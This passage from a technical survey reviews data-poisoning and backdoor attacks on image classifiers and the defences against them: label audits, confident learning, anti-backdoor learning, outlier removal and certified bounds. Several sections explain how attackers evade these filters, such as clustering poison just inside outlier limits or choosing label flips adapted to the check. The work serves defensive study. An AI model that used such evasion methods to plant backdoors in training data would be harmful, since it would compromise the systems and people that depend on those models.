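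The test works because the classifier had never seen the trigger and could classify the images only by their ordinary content. It therefore requires a set of trustworthy images. Taking these from a safety project's independent verification dataset would compromise that dataset's independence, because it would then have been used to clean the training data.

The 80 or so poisoned images that remain could still be enough for an attack, since Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) report in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that some powerful attacks succeed with 50 or 100. However, a reviewer should be able to recognise a visible trigger from twenty examples and search for the other images that contain it.

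The human review step in this procedure does not catch clean-label poison. The alterations that make such images harder to classify may well put them near the top of the high-loss list, but the reviewer would see a bird labelled "bird" and accept the label.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find label errors without a clean dataset. The method needs only the assigned labels and, for each sample, a predicted probability of every class, which any type of classifier can supply. It is available as an open-source tool, cleanlab.

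The method first computes a threshold for each class *j*:

t_j = the average predicted probability of class j over all samples labelled j

The threshold allows for a model that is more confident about some classes than about others. The method then fills in a table called the *confident joint*:

C[i][j] = the number of samples labelled i whose predicted probability of class j is at least t_j

If a sample reaches the threshold for several classes, it counts only towards the one with the highest probability. The table's diagonal counts samples whose label matches that class, and the other entries count suspected errors. Suppose the threshold for stop signs is 0.90. If an image is labelled "speed limit" but the model assigns a 0.93 probability to "stop sign", it counts as a mislabelled stop sign. The method scales the counts to match the number of samples in each class, estimates how often each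 true class receives each label, and removes the suspected errors before the final training.

Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to find label errors in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that many researchers had presumed to be error-free. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they estimated that 645 images of missiles were labeled as the broader class "projectile". Removing suspected errors moderately improved the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet.

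The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A leopard image is more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard image has the same chance of being mislabeled "jaguar", independently of the others. A typical backdoor attack violates this assumption because the wrong label depends on whether the image contains the trigger.

Violating the assumption would matter less if the predicted probabilities were still reliable. Northcutt and colleagues require them to be out-of-sample, meaning that each sample's prediction comes from a model that did not train on it. Developers usually do this by cross-validation, dividing the data into, say, five parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other four. This works well for isolated accidents. A model that has never seen a particular mislabelled stop sign cannot have memorised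 its wrong label, and it has learned the right one from thousands of correctly labelled stop signs.

When cross-validation holds out a poisoned sample, the model still trains on most of the other samples from the same attack. Suppose fifty stop signs have a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit". In five-fold cross-validation, each training set contains about forty of them, and a model trained on those forty can learn that the sticker means "speed limit". It then gives the "speed limit" label a high probability for the about ten held-out images, and the confident joint counts their labels as correct.

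By this reasoning, confident learning should catch triggered poison when there is too little of it to teach the models the trigger, and miss it when there is enough. It should also catch poison in a narrow range where there is enough to plant a backdoor in the final model but not in the checking models, which each train on only part of the data. If the data is split into two parts instead of five, each checking model sees only about half of the poison, so an attack that uses just the forty images it needs would fall in this range. A developer could widen the range by training each checking model on a smaller share of the data, but those models would be somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. The developer could also avoid the problem by replacing the cross-validated models with one trained on trusted data, but that requires the same kind of clean set as the filtering test above.

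### Training on low-loss samples

Noise-robust training leaves wrong labels in the dataset and tries to limit their influence. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so wrongly labelled samples keep a high loss early in training, and many methods rely on this. Co-teaching trains two networks at once, and each selects low-loss samples for the other to learn from. DivideMix fits two overlapping distributions to the losses, treats the high-loss group as unlabelled, and uses the networks to generate new labels for it. Both methods treat a low loss as a sign that the label is probably right.

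By contrast, Li and colleagues found that models often learn backdoor samples faster than clean ones. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, using nine different attacks. For every attack, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of them, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. This loss fell faster for stronger attacks.

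A trigger is usually the same simple pattern in many images and always appears with the same label, so a network learns it more easily than it learns a varied category such as birds. A training method that favours low-loss samples is therefore likely to keep these poisoned images and discard unusual but correctly labelled ones, such as a stop sign in heavy snow.

Li and colleagues report that discarding the samples with the *lowest* loss does not work on its own. The loss on poisoned images falls rapidly only on average, so some of them keep a high loss and stay in the dataset. After about twenty passes, many clean images also have a low loss.

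The method therefore changes the training to widen the gap. During the first stage, it replaces the usual loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ, so training pushes a sample's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5. The loss on clean samples stays near 0.5, but the loss on backdoor samples falls so quickly that the constraint fails to hold many of them there. After 20 of the 100 passes, the method isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. It then continues to train on the others while increasing the loss on the isolated ones, which breaks the link between the trigger and its label.

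The table shows results on the German traffic-sign benchmark GTSRB. Without poison, clean accuracy was 97.87% with ordinary training and 96.41% with this method.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, anti-backdoor learning | Clean accuracy, anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A fixed patch | 100% | 0.03% | 96.01% |
| Trojan | A pattern computed from a trained network | 99.80% | 0.36% | 94.95% |
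| Dynamic | A pattern that varies with the image | 100% | 6.24% | 95.80% |
| SIG | A faint wave over the whole image | 97.13% | 5.13% | 96.33% |
| Blend | Another image mixed into the whole picture | 100% | 24.59% | 93.14% |

SIG is a clean-label attack, so label inspection could not have found its poison. Learning speed revealed it because that measure does not depend on whether the label is wrong. Blend was harder to remove. Li and colleagues suspect this is because its trigger resembles natural patterns in clean images.

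The main experiments used a poison rate of 10%, far more than many attacks need. An attacker who knows about the method could also try to make the model learn the trigger more slowly, and two of the nine attacks already slowed the fall in loss somewhat. Li and colleagues argue that such an attacker must accept a weaker attack or poison more of the data.

### Comparing labels with those of similar samples

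Attackers who only want to lower accuracy do not need a trigger, and the wrong labels they plant are easier to find. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces research on such label flipping to 2011, when Biggio and colleagues found that carefully chosen flips could harm even classifiers trained with robust methods. Another survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), describes an attack on spam filters that significantly reduced detection by relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate.

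Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, tested an attack and a defence. Their attacker tries each possible label flip, keeps the one that most increases the classifier's error, and repeats. The defence finds the *k* samples most similar to each training sample. If the most common label among them makes up at least a share η, the defence gives the training sample that label.

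The experiments used linear classifiers trained on 100 samples from each of three two-class datasets: breast tumours, the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and spam. Flipping 20 of the 100 labels multiplied the average error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. Relabelling brought the error close to its level without an attack on the tumour and spam data, and only slightly above that level on the digits. It also made the classifiers slightly worse when there was no attack, because it changed some correct labels.

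The defence works because an attacker who wants the greatest damage tends to flip samples far from the boundary between the classes, where the flips stand out because the neighbours clearly belong to the true class. A more patient attacker could flip samples near the boundary or flip a whole cluster. With *k* = 10 and η = 0.5, six neighbours with the same wrong label are enough for the defence to keep that label on a flipped sample, or to assign it to a correctly labelled one. Paudice and colleagues leave stealthier and coordinated flips to future work. The defence also used 100 trusted samples to choose *k*.

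### Backdoors planted through labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduces FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only training labels. It is designed for cases where the developer collects the images but outsiders label them, as on crowdsourcing platforms. The changed labels imitate the effect of ordinary backdoor poison on training, so the trigger appears only in inputs to the finished model.

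In the main experiment, a faint wave pattern made the model classify trucks as deer. The choice of labels mattered far more than their number:

| Changed labels (of 50,000) | How the attacker chose them | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 150 | FLIP | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| 500 | FLIP | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | FLIP | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | At random | 91.0% | 16.2% |
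| 5,000 | At random | 83.0% | 94.9% |

Jha and colleagues also tested how much the attacker needs to know. Labels optimised for one network worked almost as well on a similar one, with 98% success from 1,500 changes. Success fell to 40% when the victim instead trained only the last layer of a large pretrained network. With 1,500 changes, an attacker who knew only a fifth of the training images reached 22%, compared with 74% for two fifths and 92% for three fifths. Dividing the labelling among several suppliers that do not collude could therefore weaken the attack. FLIP was also weak when the trigger was three altered pixels, reaching 30% with 1,500 changes.

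A reviewer who looks at the images can see that the labels are wrong. Based on Dey and Islam's counts for the truck-to-deer attack with 1,500 changes, a random sample of 500 images would contain about 15 of the changed ones, of which about 12 would be labelled "deer" and 13 would show trucks. People don't regularly mistake trucks for deer, so a reviewer who tallied the errors by class would have strong reason to be suspicious. The 3% error rate alone would probably not raise suspicion, because crowdsourced labels are noisy anyway. In the dog-to-cat attack, even a tally could look like ordinary confusion between similar animals.

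### Label audits on FLIP-poisoned data

In October 2026, Dey and Islam published a direct test of label-cleaning methods on this attack. They scored how suspicious each training label was, deleted the most suspicious images, and retrained the model on the rest. One of their checks, which resembles the defence by Paudice and colleagues, scores each sample by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. Another averages the images of each class into a prototype and tests whether a sample is closer to another class's prototype than to its own.

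Similarity between images depends on the features used to describe them, and the researchers varied these while keeping the check itself the same. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the nearest-neighbour check on the dog-to-cat attack, it was:

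- 0.546 with features from the model trained on the poisoned labels;
- 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that learned without labels;
- 0.995 with features from the same type of network as the victim, trained on the correct labels.

In the first case, training had moved the mislabelled dogs close to the cats to fit their labels, so those labels matched their neighbours' and appeared correct. The third case cannot serve as a defence because it requires correct labels, but it rules out poor features in this type of network as the explanation. The comparison supports the concern about cross-validated confident learning but does not test it directly, because FLIP's training images contain no trigger.

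Dey and Islam then ran each check on the DINOv2 features and deleted the same number of images with each, 2,981 for truck to deer and 2,728 for dog to cat. They ran confident learning with cross-validated predictions.

| Check | Attack success after retraining, truck to deer | Attack success after retraining, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
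| Nearest neighbours | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Class prototypes | 0.2% | 25.7% |

Confident learning weakened the backdoor, but it still worked more than half the time. On dog to cat, confident learning had an AUROC of 0.959, slightly above the prototype check's 0.951, even though the prototype check weakened the attack far more. AUROC covers the whole ranking, which is mostly obviously clean samples, but deletion removes only the samples at the top. The area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to the top, was 0.353 for confident learning and 0.727 for the prototype check. A developer who compares tools by AUROC could therefore choose the less protective one.

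They also tried deleting the samples with the highest loss in the victim model. FLIP's poisoned samples tend to have a higher loss than clean ones, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found, because its training images have no trigger to make the wrong labels easy to learn. But the losses of the two groups overlap heavily. To catch 90% of the poison, the loss filter deleted 14,382 clean images in the truck-to-deer attack and 29,393 in the dog-to-cat attack, while the prototype check deleted 69 and 2,082. A developer who does not know which kind of poison to expect therefore cannot tell whether to delete high-loss or low-loss samples.

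How well the neighbour check works depends on the pair of classes. Before running the attacks, Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class could be given another class's label without disagreeing with most of their neighbours. They found 265 dogs that could be labelled as cats this way, but no trucks that could be labelled as deer. On the three pairs where the count was above zero, about a quarter of the attack survived the prototype check. They tested only one pair with a count of zero, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds for traffic signs, an attack that swaps the labels of two speed limits should be harder to clean up than one that labels stop signs as speed limits.

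An attacker who knows the check can exploit such lookalikes. In the dog-to-cat attack, the attacker could change 579 labels while staying below the prototype check's threshold, and the check then found only 1.4% of the changes. With the cruder nearest-neighbour check, the attacker could hide only 5 changes at the same level of stealth. In a further test of adaptive attacks, the success rate after deletion was between 14% and 24%, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack. Deletion accounted for only four or five percentage points of that reduction, and most of the rest came from the attacker's need to stay hidden. A check can therefore limit an attack even when it finds little of the poison. However, this attacker only chose which labels to change, and one who redesigned the attack around the check might succeed more often.

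The audit is quick, since computing the DINOv2 features took only about 8% as long as training the model once. A serious limitation is that it relies on DINOv2 separating the classes well. DINOv2 does so on CIFAR-10, where nearest neighbours alone give 96.3% accuracy, but Dey and Islam warn that it may do worse on unfamiliar material such as medical scans. Jha and colleagues found that SPECTRE, a detector designed for backdoors, reduced FLIP's success rate to 1.7% when the attack changed 1,500 labels.

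### Guarantees against a limited number of flips

None of these checks can guarantee that an unseen attack will fail. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) presents a defense with a mathematical guarantee. It adds so much random label noise during training that a few deliberately changed labels make little difference.

In a task with two classes, "stop" and "speed limit", a developer could train many classifiers, each time flipping every label independently with a probability of 40%, and use the majority answer for each new image. If an attacker changes one label from "stop" to "speed limit", that label reads "stop" in 40% of the training runs instead of 60%, so the change can affect at most 20% of the runs. If 75% of the classifiers say "stop" for a given image, at least 55% would still say "stop" with that one label changed, so the majority answer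 cannot change. The actual method computes this kind of bound for linear classifiers without training thousands of them.

The guarantee applies to one prediction at a time and only up to a certain number of changed labels. Covering more changes requires a larger majority or more random noise, and noise close to 50% leaves the classifiers little to learn from. To rule out FLIP, the guarantee would have to cover several hundred changes, since 500 already gave the attacker 87% success. It also covers only labels, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who puts stickers on the training images. A prediction covered by the guarantee may still be wrong, so the developer also needs ordinary accuracy tests.

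## Outlier removal against poison made to look typical

Data sanitization means removing suspicious samples, usually statistical outliers, before training. Engineers use the same technique to find damaged images and faulty sensor readings. Unlike a label check, which compares a label with the content of its sample, an outlier rule compares the whole sample with others of its class, so it could in principle also catch clean-label poison. As Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the reasoning is that poison resembling clean data should have little effect on a model, so an effective attacker would have to use samples that look different.

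### How outlier removal works

The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer estimates what is normal for each class, for example by averaging the features of all samples labelled "stop". This average is the class centre.
2. Software scores each sample by how far it departs from normal.
3. Software removes the samples with the highest scores, such as the top 5% of each class.
4. The developer trains the model on the rest.

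Koh and colleagues tested five scoring rules. In the table, *x* stands for a sample's features, which are numbers that describe it, such as pixel values, word counts or the output of an inner layer of a neural network. The sample's label is *z*, and μ_z is the centre of the class with that label.

| Rule | Score | What it assumes about bad samples |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centre | Length of x − μ_z | They lie far from the class average |
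| Slab | Size of (μ₁ − μ₂) · (x − μ_z) | They lie far from the class average along the line between the two class centres |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour | They stand alone |
| Reconstruction error | Length of the part of x that the dataset's few main directions cannot reproduce | They lack the patterns that most samples share |
| Training loss | Loss on (x, z) of a model trained on all the data | The model fits them badly |

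The slab rule ignores differences that do not help tell the classes apart. In a spam filter, an unusual greeting that is equally common in both classes would not affect the score.

### Poison just inside the limit

Suppose a class has 10,000 features that vary independently around the centre, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A clean sample then lies about √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10 from the centre, because many small differences add up. The developer removes everything beyond 10.2, which keeps nearly all the clean samples. An attacker adds poisoned samples at a distance of 10, all in the same place, until they make up 3% of the class. The centre moves by

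0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.3

The poisoned samples are now 9.7 from the new centre, so the rule flags none of them, even though each deviates by 100 times the usual amount in the direction the attacker chose. The rule misses this because it measures total distance across all 10,000 directions, and a clean sample's many small deviations add up to the same total.

The other rules do little better. Clean samples in this example are about 14 apart, while each poisoned sample has neighbours at almost no distance, so the nearest-neighbour rule rates the poison as the most normal part of the class. The variance in the poisoned direction rises from 0.01 to about 2.9, which makes it one of the dataset's main directions and keeps the poison's reconstruction error low. Spectral methods designed to find backdoors treat such a direction as a warning sign. Training on all the data also strongly favours fitting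 the cluster, since fitting one of its samples fits them all and lowers their training loss. If the poison lay along the line between the class centres, the slab rule would catch it, so the attacker has to choose another direction.

These rules can fail because they estimate "normal" from data that the attacker has already changed. More poison moves the centre further. If 30% of the class is poisoned, the attacker can place the poisoned samples 14.6 from the original centre, because they pull the centre 4.4 towards themselves. They are then 10.2 from the new centre, while the clean samples are about 10.9 from it. A developer who removes the most distant 5% of the class would delete only clean samples.

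### A limit on the damage from any attack

Testing a filter against known attacks leaves open whether a cleverer one would succeed. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated how much harm any attack could do to a classifier trained after outlier removal. They count the poison rate ε relative to the clean samples, so 3% means three poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones. For any choice of the model's parameters θ, the average loss of the trained model on new data is at most about

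(average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any sample the filter accepts)

If the training set is large, the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data. Because losses are never negative, the loss on the clean training data is at most the total loss on clean and poisoned data. Training minimizes this total, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of any other θ. Against a fixed θ, the attacker does the most damage by putting all the poison on the acceptable sample on which θ has the highest loss, which gives the second term. An algorithm searches for the θ with the lowest limit and produces a candidate attack in the process.

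The limit holds only if training loss predicts test loss and if removing outliers from the clean data barely changes the model. The calculation requires a convex loss, which suits linear classifiers but not deep networks. It also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing filters during design, not for guaranteeing a deployed system.

They first gave the filter an unrealistic advantage by letting it use the true class centres, and combined the distance and slab rules. On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even at ε = 30% (about 3,900 poisoned digits or 540 poisoned animal images). The calculated limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. On IMDB, a collection of reviews labelled as positive or negative, 3% of poison (750 reviews) raised the error from 12% to 23%.

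The difference comes from how the data are distributed. The two digits form well-separated groups, so a sample that stays close to the centre of the 1s cannot do much to make 1s look like 7s. The reviews have 89,527 word-count features, most of them irrelevant to the reviewer's opinion, and the class centres lie close together. As in the example above, many small differences add up, so the filter has to accept samples far from the centre, and the attacker can place poison at that distance in the direction that does most harm. A developer therefore needs to repeat the calculation for each new dataset before relying on the filter there.

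When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack at ε = 30% raised the error from about 1% to 40% on the digits and from about 1% to 22% on dogs and fish. The attack shifted the centres, which rotated the line between them that the slab rule uses. When ε was 5% or less, both image datasets remained safe.

### Attacks designed to pass the rules

Koh and colleagues then built three attacks to get past all five rules in the table. Their attacker knows the training procedure, the clean data and the test set, and adds up to 3% poisoned data. The filter removes 5% of each class, which is more than enough to delete every poisoned sample if it ranks them correctly. For the strongest reported attack, the table gives the error under the rule that defended best, so even a developer who had picked that rule would have had that much error.

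| Dataset | Clean samples | Poisoned samples added | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (reviews) | 25,000 | 750 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 54 | 1% | 8% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 390 | 0.7% | No appreciable change |

A little poison hardly affects the distance and slab rules, so the attacker searches for the most harmful samples within the region they accept. The attacker also puts the poison in a few tight clusters to pass the nearest-neighbour, reconstruction and loss rules. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering does not weaken the attack for some linear classifiers, because copies of just two poisoned samples, one in each class, can achieve any result that many different samples can. Deleting duplicates does not solve the problem, because the attacker can make the copies differ with small random changes.

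At a 3% poison rate, shifting the centres helped the attack little. On the spam data, an attacker who ignored the shift and planned around the clean centres did only a few percentage points worse. Replacing the average with a statistic that resists outliers, such as a median, would therefore not have stopped this attack, although it would help against the 30% attacks described above. At low poison rates, attacks work because harmful samples can fit inside the accepted region.

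The distance rule is essential because without it a few extreme samples can change a linear model arbitrarily. The slab and loss rules each reduced the error by a few points, while the nearest-neighbour and reconstruction rules had almost no effect. The loss rule worked much better when the attacker was wrong about the defender's training algorithm or loss function, so keeping these details secret would have helped the defender. Koh and colleagues nonetheless assume an attacker who knows them, as security research usually does.

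These attacks may be harder in practice, for two reasons that don't apply to targeted attacks. The poisoned emails are lists of word counts that need not correspond to any readable sentence, so a person who opened one might notice something wrong. Like other availability poisoning, the attacks would also show up in an ordinary accuracy test on trusted data.

### Clean-label images that collide in feature space

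An image can look ordinary to a person and still produce unusual features inside a neural network. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to make a model misclassify one chosen image, the target *t*. The attacker starts with an ordinary image *b* of another class and looks for a poisoned version *p*:

p = arg min ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

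Here f(x) is the output of the network's last layer before classification. The first term makes the poison resemble the target in feature space, and the second keeps it close to the original image in pixels. If the target is a fish and the original is a dog, the poison looks like a dog, so a reviewer correctly labels it "dog". A model trained on it may then extend its "dog" region far enough to include the fish, which the attacker does not have to alter.

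The attack worked in all 1,099 trials on a classifier of dogs and fish. Each trial used one poisoned image among 1,801 (0.06%). Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the attacker knew the network and the developer retrained only its last layer. That layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues note that 100% success is not generally possible.

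An outlier rule that measures pixels has little to detect, because the poisoned image is about as typical as the original dog image. A rule that uses the network's features might flag it as a "dog" among the fish. But when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers, the network learned to place the poisoned image back among its own class, and the decision boundary hardly moved. This made the attack harder, with a success rate of at most 60% using about 50 poisoned images. It also means the poison can look normal in the finished model's features, as the wrong labels did in Dey and Islam's experiments.

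*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) presents an attack that does not depend on a fixed feature space. Each training sample pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called a gradient. The attacker alters ordinary images so that their combined gradient resembles the one that would make the model misclassify the target. Geiping reports that this *gradient matching* was the first method to cause targeted errors in modern networks trained from scratch on the full-sized ImageNet.

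*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes *Narcissus*, a clean-label backdoor in which the attacker trains a substitute model on public images and examples of the target class, then searches for a trigger that pushes any input strongly towards that class. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the class, so it should make them look more typical to a network. A rule that removes the samples farthest from the centre would then keep them. *Narcissus* (2022) reports that poisoning 0.05% of the training data or less was enough, or at most 25 images in a dataset of 50,000. None of the defences it tested fully stopped the attack.

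### How realistic the image attacks are

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) argue that published success rates depended heavily on convenient test conditions. They reproduced four attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. The attack by Shafahi and colleagues succeeded in 92% of trials in the reproduction, but only 51% when the model trained with the usual optimiser and with randomly cropped and flipped images. The success rate of a related attack, *convex polytope*, fell from 88% to 19%. That of a backdoor attack with a hidden trigger fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used a more common type of network.

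They also found that some supposedly clean images were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that was unrecognisable. When they limited the change in pixel brightness to 8 steps on a 255-step scale, every attack became less effective. An attacker therefore has to give up some strength to hide the changes, and a study that does not limit visible changes can overstate the threat.

Later work supports this criticism for the older attack, from *Poison Frogs*, but not for the newer one, gradient matching. Han and colleagues used the benchmark's settings with 500 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 (1%) and ran 20 trials for each setting. The *Poison Frogs* attack succeeded in only 15% of trials with changes of up to 8 steps and 35% with changes of up to 22. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% and 100% of trials at the same two limits, even though it attacked networks trained from scratch and the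 attacker did not know their final parameters. The size and variety of the data still seem to matter. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, the attack that had performed best on the smaller dataset succeeded in only 30% of trials with 250 poisoned images.

Average success rates can also hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested gradient matching on 100 images of aeroplanes, trying to get each image misclassified as each of nine other classes at a poison rate of 1%. The average success rate was 78.9%, but the attack succeeded every time for 59% of the image-class pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17%. Images that a clean model classified inconsistently during training were easier to attack. For a vehicle, such images may well include worn or partly hidden signs,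 which already cause the most difficulty. The attacker in this study knew the clean training data and the type of network, and Xu and colleagues warn that attacks without this knowledge do much worse.

Targeted attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution, so Xu and colleagues suggest identifying the most vulnerable inputs and protecting those, rather than searching the training data for unusual samples, which is the usual approach. Their method requires a clean model and a list of inputs that matter, which a safety project is more likely to have than most developers.

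### Filters tested on recent clean-label attacks

Han and colleagues compared several filters on the same poisoned datasets. Deep k-NN removes samples whose label differs from the most common label among their neighbours. EPIC removes samples whose gradients are isolated. Meta-Sift ranks samples by how likely they are to be clean, and in this test it removed the lowest 1,000. SAGE, their own method, compares each image with 20 that an expert has confirmed as clean and two confirmed as poisoned. The table shows the results for gradient matching with changes of up to 16 steps.

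| Filter | Poisoned images removed (of 500) | Total images removed (of 50,000) | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |

EPIC deleted 40% of the dataset but only 12% of the poison, or about 60 of the 500 poisoned images. Random deletion would have removed about 200, so the poison was considerably more typical than the clean data by EPIC's measure.

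The low attack success rates are harder to interpret. Attack success fell from 95% to 10% even though Deep k-NN left 461 poisoned images in place. Accuracy also fell by almost five points, far more than removing 225 images would normally cause. Training may have differed in some other way between the filtered and unfiltered runs, which could explain part of the drop in attack success. The rates also come from only 20 trials, so a rate of 5% represents one success.

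SAGE's results show that even two known poisoned images can help a lot, though a developer who has them already knows about the attack. On *Narcissus*, at a poison rate of 1%, SAGE reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 13%, so the backdoor still worked on about one triggered image in eight.

Outlier rules have also done poorly outside image classification. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that learn from labels supplied by antivirus programs. The attack exploits differences in how the antivirus programs and the detector separate harmful files from harmless ones. Its average success rate was 92% without a defence and stayed close to that for most combinations of detector and defence. The paper attributes this partly to the design of most defences, which rely on poison having unusual features, an abnormal loss or a consistent trigger.

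### What outlier removal stops

Outlier removal is much more effective against attackers who ignore it. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the five rules. One of them, which repeatedly adds the acceptable sample with the highest loss, reached an error of only 10% on the spam data under the loss rule, even after the researchers improved it. The version redesigned to keep the loss low reached 24%. Filtering therefore forces an attacker to learn about the defence and do more work, and it removes extreme samples, very few of which could be enough to damage a model.

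Some backdoor poison is also unusual enough to find. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested a filter on CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web. The filter compared how isolated each sample was with how isolated its neighbours were, and removed the 10% that were most isolated by this measure. After retraining, the attack success rate was below 1% for all but two attacks, for which it was slightly higher. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) reports that poisoned samples lay much farther out in their target class than clean ones, so a filter could remove them without a trusted reference set. Both findings depend on the attack leaving its samples isolated.

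Detection also depends on the size of the alteration. In *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators*, Smutny (2025) trained a network to recognise images of one class and flagged those that scored low. This method detected all the tested poison once the alteration reached a magnitude of 0.20. If this is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, it is more than six times the limit of 8/255 that researchers often set for clean-label attacks. The method could protect a particularly important class, such as stop signs, from large alterations.

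### The loss of rare legitimate samples

An outlier filter that removes a fixed share of each class does so even when the data contain no poison. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, removing 5% would delete about 2,600 of the 52,000 images, or about 60 per class if the 43 classes are equal in size. The images farthest from the centre are likely to show signs in heavy rain, in fog or behind branches, which the developer must collect under requirement DR5.

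Suppose 12 of the 1,200 stop-sign images show dense fog. All 12 could be among the 60 that the filter removes, and the model would then learn nothing about stop signs in fog. If 1% of the stop-sign images in the test set are also foggy, failing on all of them lowers stop-sign accuracy by at most one percentage point. The developer could accept this as a minor loss in accuracy for better security, although the filter has removed the examples that the model needs in a dangerous situation.

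Results from Han and colleagues suggest that average accuracy is a poor guide to such losses. In their tests where the developer retrained an existing network, EPIC removed about 9,200 of the 50,000 images, at least 8,700 of them clean. Average accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 94.7%, the same as without a filter. These averages don't measure how the removals affected accuracy on rare images.

In the same study, SAGE wrongly removed more clean images when its definition of normal left out part of the data. It removed about 180 to 220 when the confirmed clean images came from every class, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues chose them at random without balancing the classes. A reference set of sunny road scenes could cause a similar problem for images taken in snow, although the study did not test this.

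A developer can lose fewer legitimate images by sending the flagged ones to a reviewer instead of deleting them. Reviewing 2,600 images is feasible, and the reviewer can keep a foggy stop sign but reject a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Review would do little against clean-label poison, since 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of it in a test that Han and colleagues cite. The developer should also repeat the completeness check after filtering, because filtering changes the training data.

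A filter can instead estimate what is normal separately for each condition, comparing foggy signs only with other foggy signs. This protects rare images but makes small groups easier to manipulate. Three poisoned samples added to the 12 foggy stop signs would make up 20% of that group, enough to move its centre considerably, but only 0.25% of the whole class.

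## Representativeness and coverage measures against rare triggers

Unlike label audits and outlier filters, which check individual samples, measures of balance, representativeness and coverage describe the dataset as a whole. Engineers use them to find data that are missing or too scarce, such as stop signs in heavy rain. These measures mostly miss poison because it is data that should not be there, usually in amounts too small to change the overall mix. The main exception is an attack on one small group of ordinary inputs, because the attack can stand out when engineers examine that group separately.

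### Class balance

A simple measure of balance divides the size of each class by the average class size, so every class in a perfectly balanced dataset scores 1. In the traffic-sign example by Hawkins, 52,000 images in 43 classes give an average of 1,209 per class. If the stop-sign and speed-limit classes are both of average size and an attacker relabels 52 stop signs as "speed limit", the score falls to 0.96 for stop signs and rises to 1.04 for speed limits. A 4% difference is unremarkable in images from real roads, where some signs are far more common than others. An attacker who alters images that already belong to the target class does not change the counts.

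Class counts are more informative when the developer knows what they should be. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images per class. Dey and Islam's tallies for the FLIP attack imply that it left at most 3,900 images labelled "truck" and at least 6,000 labelled "deer". Anyone who knew the dataset's design would notice the difference. A developer who sends newly collected images to outside annotators has no known class sizes to compare with the labels that come back.

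### Distance to the target distribution

To measure representativeness, engineers compare the mix of the dataset with the mix they expect in use. One common measure is the total variation distance:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

P(c) is the share of the dataset in category *c*, and Q(c) is the share expected in use. The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that share no categories. If 80% of the images are sunny and 20% rainy, but the vehicle will drive in sun 60% of the time and in rain 40%, the distance is 0.2.

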